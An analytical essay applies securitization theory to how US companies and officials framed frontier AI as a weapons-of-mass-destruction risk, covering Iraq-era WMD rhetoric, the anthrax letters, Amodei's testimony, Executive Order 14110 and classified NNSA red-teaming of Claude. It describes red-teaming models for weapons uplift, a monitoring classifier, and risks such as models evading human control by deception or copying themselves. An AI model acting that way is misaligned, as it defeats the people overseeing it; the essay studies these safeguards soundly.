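# Treating frontier AI as a weapons-of-mass-destruction threat: a securitization analysis

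## Securitization theory and the term "weapons of mass destruction"

Since 2023, AI companies, government officials and legislators, most of them American, have described the most capable AI models as a possible route to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and later to damaging cyberattacks. The main worry is that someone who lacks the training to make a nerve agent or grow a pathogen might get the missing knowledge from a model. Specialists call this extra ability "uplift". Governments have responded with classified tests, export restrictions and draft laws, and companies have added safeguards to their own products. Both responses treat a kind of commercial software as a matter of national security.

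Securitization theory, a branch of international relations, studies how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. In outline, someone with standing presents the issue as a threat to survival, the people whose agreement matters accept the claim, and their acceptance lets a government take measures that its normal rules would forbid. This can happen whether or not the danger is real, and real dangers are not always securitized. Road traffic kills far more people than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, points out, but governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Saying that someone securitized AI therefore does not imply that they were wrong about the danger.

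### Security as a speech act

In the 1980s, security scholars disagreed about what their field should cover. Traditionalists limited it to armies and war, while reformers wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver criticized the reformers for still assuming, like the traditionalists, that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better.

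Wæver took his alternative from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. Wæver treated "security" the same way. A state representative who utters the word moves a development into a special category, and thereby claims a right to use whatever means are needed to block it. By his definition, something is a security problem when elites declare it one.

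The special right comes from war. War tests whether a state will survive as a sovereign unit, and all other questions can wait because they depend on its survival. Wæver argued that politicians can carry this pattern of challenge, defence and escalation into non-military fields. He doubted that it suited pollution, noting that security has traditionally meant a contest between wills, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional. The pattern fits weapons well because a weapon has a user who means harm. A speaker who describes AI as a weapons risk therefore introduces a hostile will, which is missing from descriptions of software as faulty or unfair.

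Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They were colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, hence the name "Copenhagen School". Baele and Thomson set out the sequence in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*. A securitizing actor, who may be a political leader, a government agency, a lobbyist or a pressure group, declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is usually the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or (in what theorists call macrosecuritization) humanity as a whole. This declaration is a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization if the relevant audience accepts it. Acceptance allows extraordinary measures, meaning actions that normal rules or procedures would not have permitted.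 A move is more likely to fail if the speaker has little authority or chooses a bad moment.

According to the 1998 book, as quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), securitization requires only that the claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible to justify. On that reading, a government that wins the argument but never uses its new powers has still securitized the issue. The book gives no way to measure resonance, however. Some researchers treat a policy change as the sign of it, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has settled how large a change must be to count.

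### Desecuritization, and when securitization is justified

Wæver wanted fewer issues treated as security matters, a view he drew from watching Cold War Europe. Communist governments could call almost any contact with the West a threat to the system's survival and suppress it on those grounds, so people who wanted change had to pursue it without provoking that response. West Germany's Ostpolitik, its policy of rapprochement with the East, helped stabilize the existing order for the time being and so took away some of the regimes' excuses for repression. In 1989 the security claim stopped working altogether. The ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to be the one to call the country to order. Wæver summed up the lesson as "less security, more politics!" and called the return of an issue from emergency handling to ordinary bargaining "desecuritization".

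The history reflects a general worry that elites who decide what counts as security can use the label to take control of almost any issue, and that outsiders have little standing to object. Stefan Elbe takes a more balanced view in his work on HIV/AIDS, which Baele and Thomson summarize. Calling an epidemic a security threat can push it up the agenda and free up money for it. It can also favour national responses over international cooperation, and shift the work from civil society to military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

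Other scholars think Wæver overstated the harm, and some writers on climate change want emergency treatment for their subject because it would mobilize resources. Rita Floyd tried to settle the matter with moral philosophy. Her "just securitization theory", which borrows from the just war tradition, sets conditions that must all be met for securitization to be just. The 2011 version required that the threat to survival objectively exist, that the referent object be morally legitimate (which for Floyd means that it serves human well-being), and that the response be appropriate to the threat. In her 2019 book *The Morality of Security* she added that the actor must sincerely intend to protect the referent object, that the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and that securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful options.

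Floyd requires the threat to be objective, which brings back the question of whether it is real, a question Wæver had set aside. This condition is hard to check for a weapon that nobody has built yet, because the evidence consists of estimates of what an attacker could do and would want to do. The people with the best access to that evidence are often the ones claiming that the threat exists.

### Audiences, offices and experts

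The Copenhagen School argued that securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts it, but wrote very little about the audience. Thierry Balzacq led the effort to fill this gap. He treats securitization as an exchange between speaker and listeners, whose outcome depends on how much power each side has and on the circumstances in which they meet. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka distinguish between two things an audience can give: moral support, and a formal mandate such as a vote in the legislature. They reserve the term "enabling audience" for the body whose consent empowers someone to act. In their example, Tony Blair failed to win British public support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. A researcher who looked only at opinion polls would have classified his attempt at securitization as a failure.

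Theorists also disagree about the role of context. The same warning can seem absurd one year and obvious the next, and Balzacq concluded that circumstances partly determine who is believed. Vuori sides with Wæver, arguing that an analyst can account for context without abandoning speech act theory. On either view, an explanation of why a claim succeeded should include what came just before it, such as an attack, a war or a product launch.

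Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, sometimes called the Paris School, shifted attention from speeches to the routine work of security professionals. They argue that police officers, border guards and intelligence staff turn an issue such as migration into a security matter by collecting data, profiling travellers and linking databases. Huysmans calls such acts "little security nothings". They can have this effect without a minister declaring a threat or anyone suspending a law. Basaran's example is the airport waiting zone, which looks exceptional but often rests on ordinary legislation. Bigo adds that security professionals tend to draw new problems into their own field, partly by convincing others that they have more accurate knowledge of the danger.

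This gives researchers much more evidence to study. It also makes securitization harder to disprove, because if routine data collection counts as evidence, almost any agency with a database can be said to securitize. Baele and Thomson report complaints that the concept has become a catch-all. The complaint seems fair unless the analyst can also show that the routine displaced some other way of handling the issue.

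In a 2009 article on cyber security, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued that specialists gain the authority to make securitizing moves themselves, because most politicians and voters lack the knowledge to judge the danger and have to take the specialists' word for it. They call this pattern "technification", in which a speaker presents a political question as a technical one for neutral experts to answer, and dissenters without the training have no standing. The dependence on specialists is stronger for frontier AI, since the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that sells it.

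Hansen had earlier objected that an analyst who studies only the speeches of the powerful will miss people whose insecurity never gets a hearing. The research also has problems of method, because it has mostly studied moves that succeeded and few researchers explain how they chose their speeches. Interest in the theory is also mostly European. By Baele and Thomson's count, the European journal *Security Dialogue* has published more than seventy articles on securitization since 1995, compared with three in the American journal *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*. This probably helps explain why arguments about AI in Washington rarely use the theory's vocabulary, even when they involve securitization.

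### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Officials often speak of danger but call for monitoring, standards and safety margins rather than emergency powers. The Copenhagen framework has no obvious place for this. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a three-way distinction adapted from Rhinard and colleagues, and found both emergency and precautionary language in American texts on AI.

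| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that government can measure and adjust |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
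| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

Governments can treat a dangerous virus stored in a laboratory as a threat, a risk or a matter of ordinary politics. An official who announces that terrorists are about to steal the virus, and sends in troops, is treating it as a threat, with an adversary and no time to wait. An official who requires locks, inventories and a yearly inspection because a theft might happen some day is managing a risk, which is a task with no end point. A legislative committee that weighs the cost of the locks against the value of the research, and takes evidence in public, is practicing ordinary politics.

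Real measures can fit more than one column. A confidential inspection regime, for example, can be precautionary in purpose and still withhold information the public would normally receive. Such hybrids can be judged by procedure, meaning whether officials could have adopted them under the existing rules, with the usual publicity and chance to object.

### One name for very different weapons

The Archbishop of Canterbury used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" in an appeal that *The Times* of London printed in December 1937, when bombers were attacking cities in Spain and China. The phrase entered diplomacy in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, but had no clear definition until a UN commission on conventional armaments supplied one in 1948. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) lists what the definition covers: atomic explosives,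 radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

The clause about future weapons left the category open, so a later speaker could propose adding a new technology. The four kinds of weapon already in it differed widely in their effects. A nuclear bomb levels a city in seconds. Poison gas kills where the wind carries it and leaves buildings standing. A contagious pathogen might kill more people than either, or it might fail to spread. A radiological device (ordinary explosive with radioactive material packed around it) would probably cause more panic and clean-up than death. A former Pentagon arms-control staffer recalls, in the word history *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon*, that colleagues in the early 1990s tried without success to discourage the term. They reasoned that nuclear weapons were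 orders of magnitude more destructive than even chemical or biological ones, and that a single category would lead to poor policy.

The meaning of the term has also narrowed and widened over time, as Oren and Solomon (2014) show in *WMD, WMD, WMD*. During the Cold War the American press mostly used it for nuclear weapons alone, and in the 1980s newspapers did not apply it to Iraq's poison gas attacks. A 1991 Security Council resolution on Iraqi disarmament revived the term in foreign policy, and in 2003 President George W. Bush applied it to those same attacks. Meanwhile, American criminal law extended it to grenades and to rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. Prosecutors brought a weapon-of-mass-destruction case against a Pennsylvania man who had mailed his former doctor a device made of black powder, a nine-volt battery, a model rocket igniter and dental floss.

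Officials now often prefer the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It covers the same four types of weapon as the 1948 list but drops the clause about future weapons, so readers know what it includes. But it still groups the four types together, so a claim about "CBRN risk" can rest on evidence about only one of them. For example, a finding that an AI model helps with virology does not show that it helps with enriching uranium.

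A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Some definitions also include potential danger. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reserves the term for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A reader who adopts that definition accepts part of a security claim before anyone has argued for it.

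### Repetition before the Iraq war

Oren and Solomon focus on how Americans used the phrase before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and they begin by counting its uses. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said "weapons of mass destruction" 13 times in a CNN interview on 8 September 2002, the first day of the White House's campaign for the war. Bush used it eight times in a 26-minute speech that October, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it 17 times at the UN Security Council the following February. The *New York Times* ran 60 articles containing the phrase in 2000, 524 in 2002 and 853 in 2003. Gallup used it in its poll questions, and the American Dialect Society made it the 2002 word of the year.

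Opponents of the war also used the phrase. Senator Bob Graham, who later voted against authorizing the war, used it seven times on the same CNN programme as Rice. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, both outspoken critics of the invasion, used it six times in one newspaper article.

From this, Oren and Solomon develop a new account of acceptance. They argue that people come to believe in a threat by taking up the phrase, as a crowd joins in a song, rather than by weighing an argument and finding it sound. Vagueness helps because people who mean different things by the words can all repeat them. Their best evidence is polling from 2002 and early 2003, which consistently found that just under 60 per cent of Americans supported an invasion and a little over a third opposed it. The autumn campaign barely changed those figures, so they conclude that persuasion cannot have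 securitized Iraq.

That inference is less certain than the counts. We would also expect flat polls if the repetition had no effect and most Americans had already made up their minds about Saddam Hussein, and Oren and Solomon grant that the rhetoric built on a consensus from the 1990s. Newspapers would also print the phrase more often as a war over such weapons approached, whether or not it affected their readers. And if the enabling audience was Congress, national polls were the wrong measure of acceptance.

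Critics who dispute a policy but keep using its vocabulary leave the underlying category unchallenged. Americans argued at length about whether to invade Iraq, but hardly anyone argued about whether mustard gas belongs in the same class as a hydrogen bomb. The abbreviation "WMD" made that question easier to skip because it hides the words a reader might otherwise question.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

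The American response to the anthrax letters concerned a real weapon. In September and October 2001, within weeks of the 11 September attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The securitizing actors were Bush, his officials and leading members of Congress, some of whom had to leave their offices during decontamination. They presented the letters as a warning of larger biological attacks, with the nation and its population as the referent object. The public was already frightened and needed little persuading. The enabling audience was Congress, which could release money and change the law, and did both by near-unanimous votes. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 made laboratories register their stocks of dangerous pathogens and submit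 staff for security checks. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against such weapons. It also let the Food and Drug Administration authorize unapproved products once the government had declared an emergency.

Most of these measures fall under risk. Registration, background checks and stockpiles are precautions that Congress established through ordinary statutes. The emergency authorization comes closer to an extraordinary measure because it suspends the normal requirement for full proof that a medicine is safe and works. But it also rests on ordinary legislation, much like Basaran's airport zones, and it has outlasted the scare. Americans received the first Covid-19 vaccines under the same power.

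The gains were speed and money. Federal spending on civilian biodefence research rose from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter that this money was pulling research away from the germs that make people ill every day, which the National Institutes of Health disputed. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the growth in biodefence research also gave more people the kind of access that had made the attack possible.

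By Floyd's standards, the verdict is mixed. The danger to life was real, but it is hard to see five deaths as a threat to the nation's survival, and the case for the measures rests on attacks that had not happened. Powell later used the letters to argue for action against Iraq, although Iraq had not sent them. In his February 2003 speech to the Security Council, he held up a small vial and reminded his listeners that less than a teaspoon of anthrax in an envelope had shut down the US Senate.

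### Seven questions for each case

The seven questions used to describe the anthrax response apply unchanged to any episode in which someone presents frontier AI as a weapons threat.

1. Who made the claim, and what gave them the standing to make it? A company with a product to sell and an agency with a budget to defend can both be securitizing actors.
2. What did they say needed protection: a nation, its citizens, humanity?
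3. Whom did they have to persuade? The enabling audience may be a legislature, but it may also be one official, and the public may never hear the argument.
4. What measure followed, if any did?
5. Would the ordinary rules have allowed it?
6. What did the measure gain that slower or more open politics would not have delivered?
7. What did it cost in openness, in normal procedure or in attention to other problems, and who bore the cost?

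## 2023: companies and the White House name AI a weapons risk

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies told the public, the White House and the Senate that their own technology could one day cause deaths on a vast scale. The warning became more specific during the year. In May it concerned human extinction, with no explanation of how AI might cause it. In July it concerned biological attacks and American national security. In October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that defined the most worrying models partly by their usefulness for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

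### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a "global priority" to keep AI from causing human extinction, and it put this danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed.

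The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* offers no evidence and names no attacker. Its organizers kept it short on purpose, explaining in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. The statement therefore drew its force from the signatures. Oren and Solomon found a similar pattern before the Iraq war, when people could all repeat a phrase while meaning different things by it.

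The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the comparison with weapons more explicit, with a headline that described the risk as similar in scale to nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before building the atomic bomb. He called for a global effort as great as the one to avoid nuclear war, but proposed no specific treaty or rule.

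Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization because it names a threat to humanity's survival and, as they read it, calls for more than conventional risk management. The second reason seems weak, since the signatories didn't specify any measures. A "global priority" could mean an emergency programme or a larger research budget, and governments handle much of their pandemic preparation through ordinary public health agencies.

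### The voluntary commitments, July 2023

Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earlier in May. On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies (those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta) had agreed to voluntary commitments. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), listed biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant sources of AI risk. It also announced that an executive order was coming.

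The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The first was to "red-team" new models, which means having people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to give significant attention to five areas. The first is biological, chemical and radiological risks, described as ways a system could lower the barriers to making or using weapons. The others, in order, are hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The order is weak evidence of priorities, and three of the other commitments dealt with labelling AI-generated content, reporting on fairness, and research into discrimination and privacy.

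The promises bound the companies to very little. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading products of the day. Companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible for instructions on growing a pathogen, but each company would decide for itself when it applied. In September, a second group of companies signed a version that the White House had loosened slightly. That version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), required signatories to attend to the listed risks only where they were relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

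In securitization terms, the speaker and the audience are hard to tell apart. In May, the White House was an audience for the companies. By July, it was publishing under its own name the claim that AI posed a weapons risk, and the companies were agreeing to act on it.

### Amodei's testimony on biological attack

Four days after the announcement, Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, while loss of control over autonomous systems was further off. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the period in between, two to three years away, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology.

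Amodei's evidence was Anthropic's six-month study, with biosecurity specialists, of whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Amodei reported that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that if progress continued and nobody added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. In his spoken statement he called this a grave threat to US national security.

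The alarming part of the claim was therefore a forecast, and Amodei's testimony gives some of the estimates behind it. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying his figures gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or between 32 and 8,000 times over the period of the forecast. Nothing in the testimony connects this growth to biology, and Amodei did not say how much more powerful a model would have to be before it could supply the missing steps.

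He described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings to interested senators. He added that the officials already briefed had all found the results disquieting. He had good reason to withhold the details, since a full account of which steps AI could supply would be useful to an attacker. But this left the public unable to check a claim made by the head of a company that sold the technology. This is a clear case of the dependence on specialists that Hansen and Nissenbaum described. Researchers have since tested the claim more openly.

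Amodei anticipated the question of why he was building something so dangerous. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that safety research needed access to the most powerful models.

He asked Congress for three things:

- **Security for the AI supply chain**, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, to keep the technology away from "bad actors".
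- **Compulsory safety tests** that new models would have to pass before release. National security risks would have top priority, though the tests could also cover bias, privacy and copyright.
- **Money for the science of measurement**, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

Amodei described a threat but mostly asked for ordinary product regulation. He compared the testing regime to the rules for cars and aeroplanes, and conceded that it might slow AI development substantially.

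### How the senators responded

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows a more mixed response from the subcommittee to Amodei's theme than Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* suggests. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, accepted the urgency. He opened by saying that people kept telling him AI was "scary", and he cited the two-year timeline for biological dangers as a reason to legislate. He called the companies' new commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

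In the first round of questions, however, no senator asked about biology. Blumenthal asked about the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked how large a stake Google held in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams with cloned voices, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville musicians. Hawley said his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. On national security, he asked about Chinese components and a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He then turned to Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for ChatGPT for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

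Blumenthal later returned to pathogens, but while Amodei had described a person using AI as a tool, Blumenthal imagined an AI that might develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported a warning about "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that appears in neither Amodei's written testimony nor his opening statement.

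The Senate, as an enabling audience, heard Amodei sympathetically but did not give him a mandate, and Congress did not pass the testing regime he had asked for.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October, Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its security provisions depend on a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

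A model in this category had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) and work across many kinds of task. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gives three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

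The first example closely follows the July commitments, which also referred to lowering barriers to entry for weapons, but the White House added nuclear weapons. It also made a topic that companies had promised to examine part of a legal definition.

Nobody could yet measure such capabilities reliably, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, companies had to report on:

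- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any group of linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A group of machines at that limit, running at full capacity, would reach the general threshold in about 11.6 days. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, which shows how much biological risks worried the drafters. No model on sale at the time was publicly known to have crossed the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at future systems, as Amodei had urged. Its thresholds were also public, unlike the classified one in Executive Order 14409 of 2026.

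Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the trained models, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

### The powers behind the reporting duty

Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers, but applying it to commercial chatbots was new. In *On the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Sigh" to the use of the Act, though he thought the order mostly competent.

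A less noticed provision used stronger powers. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. He relied on a national emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual legal basis for sanctions. This was the order's only use of emergency powers against AI training, and it was based on the threat of hacking rather than biological or nuclear weapons.

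### The CBRN tasks

The weapons provisions mostly gave work to federal agencies.

| Who | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 120 days | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity |
| Department of Homeland Security | 180 days | Assess how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and advise the president on regulating such models |
| White House science office | 180 days | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
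| Agencies funding life-science research | 180 days after that framework | Require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that follow it |
| Department of Energy | 270 days | Plan tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards |
| Council of federal data officers | 270 days | Draft guidelines for reviewing government data that could help weapon makers |

The most practical of these measures was screening by companies that make DNA to order, which involves comparing orders with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening addresses a physical step that an attacker might still have to complete after getting advice from a chatbot, and it would be useful even if the forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong. The data review had a more obvious drawback, since it gave agencies a security reason to withhold information they would otherwise publish.

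### Civil rights, workers and consumers in the order

Weapons took up a small part of a long document. Biden set out eight principles, including support for workers and collective bargaining, civil rights in hiring, housing and healthcare, protection of consumers from fraud, and privacy. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 150 requirements for federal bodies. Of these, 23 (15 per cent) together covered safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and CBRN risks, and another 21 covered recruiting AI specialists into government.

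A raw count of requirements gives a hiring memo the same weight as a weapons assessment, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Its figures on deadlines are a better measure of urgency. Ninety per cent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64 per cent in the civil rights section and 50 per cent in the section on workers. Stanford HAI's earlier research found that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines more often than tasks without them.

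Who had to act also depended on the issue. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz concluded that the order mostly demanded reports, almost all from within the government. The main exception was the duty on developers of large models, which came from the order's security section. On discrimination and consumer protection, Biden told agencies to write guidance and enforce existing law.

### Counting the order's language

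Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how American texts present AI as a security matter. They collected 25 speech acts, meaning texts by people or bodies with the standing to shape debate, from government institutions, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (mainly CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "threat" and "adversary", starting with codes from securitization theory and adding more after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

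They compared Biden's order with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress.

| Code, as a share of all codings in the document | Executive order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Risk" made up another 42.24 per cent of the codings in the order. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the White House used the language of risk and the commission used the language of threat. They attribute the difference mainly to the two bodies' different jobs. They suggest the change from Donald Trump's first administration to Biden's may also have contributed, but call the evidence for this inconclusive.

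The contrast is plausible, but 25 texts cannot establish a general pattern, and this comparison uses only two. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it can be expected to contain more about regulation than a commission's strategic assessment. This order also repeatedly names the "AI Risk Management Framework" and "Sector Risk Management Agencies", which would inflate the "risk" figure if the coders counted official titles. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no check on whether a second coder would have labelled the passages the same way. None of the codes for which they give figures refers to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the study can show that the order sounds like risk management, but not how much the weapons claim contributed to that.

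### Was this securitization?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find risk-based security language in the order, but they say its reporting duty fits within "normal politics". They point out that drug companies and aircraft makers routinely report test results to regulators. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

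The comparison holds for what companies had to do. If anything, their duty was milder, because drug and aviation regulators can refuse approval, while the order gave the Commerce Department no power to block a model. But the duty had a different legal basis. Congress created the drug and aviation regulators through laws about drugs and aircraft. It had passed no such law for frontier AI, so Biden used a defence statute, which would have been a poor basis for demanding the same reports about, say, biased hiring software. The security claim therefore gave the president a power that the order's other concerns could not easily have given him.

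Judged by procedure, the duty was a routine requirement that reached companies by an unusual route. It fits risk-based securitization better than the emergency kind. The audience that mattered was Biden and his staff, who accepted the companies' warning and already had the legal means to act on it. Using an order was faster than legislating, since it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duty while Congress was still holding hearings. But it also meant there was no congressional vote, which might have made the duty last. Trump was able to revoke the order with only a signature on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

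## Classified nuclear testing of AI models

Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Energy to plan tests of AI models for nuclear and other hazards. A secrecy law from the early Cold War gives the government a near-monopoly on testing models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas someone who wants to test a model's knowledge of biology can read the journals and hire university specialists.

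### Restricted Data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the plutonium or enriched uranium they need, and using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. In principle, Restricted Data is secret even if a private person works it out from public sources.

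The courts never settled how far the rule reaches. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and pieced it together from interviews and open literature. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the case.

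The rule makes it difficult for an AI company both to write a test and to mark the answers. Good questions concentrate on the steps a weapon-maker would find hard, and a list of those steps is itself sensitive. Only someone who already knows the correct answers can tell whether a model that writes confidently about weapons physics is right or is producing plausible nonsense. Even telling the company which answers were right could reveal a secret. The people who write and mark the test therefore need security clearances, and they have to be careful about what they report back.

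A company can still test a model on unclassified material. OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear specialists question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use this method to measure how well a model answers questions from the open literature, but they cannot reliably tell whether its answers go beyond that literature.

### From red-teaming to a classifier

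The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the testing public that November. Anthropic had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that nobody had put a frontier model in a top secret environment before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

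Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that only the federal government had the expertise to evaluate certain risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said the agency was "uniquely situated" to do so. Bigo would expect security professionals to claim a new problem for their own field in this way, but here the law had already assigned them the field.

After about a year the work moved on from looking for problems to building a safeguard. Anthropic described the process in August 2025:

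1. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
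4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the intended labels. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations with Claude.

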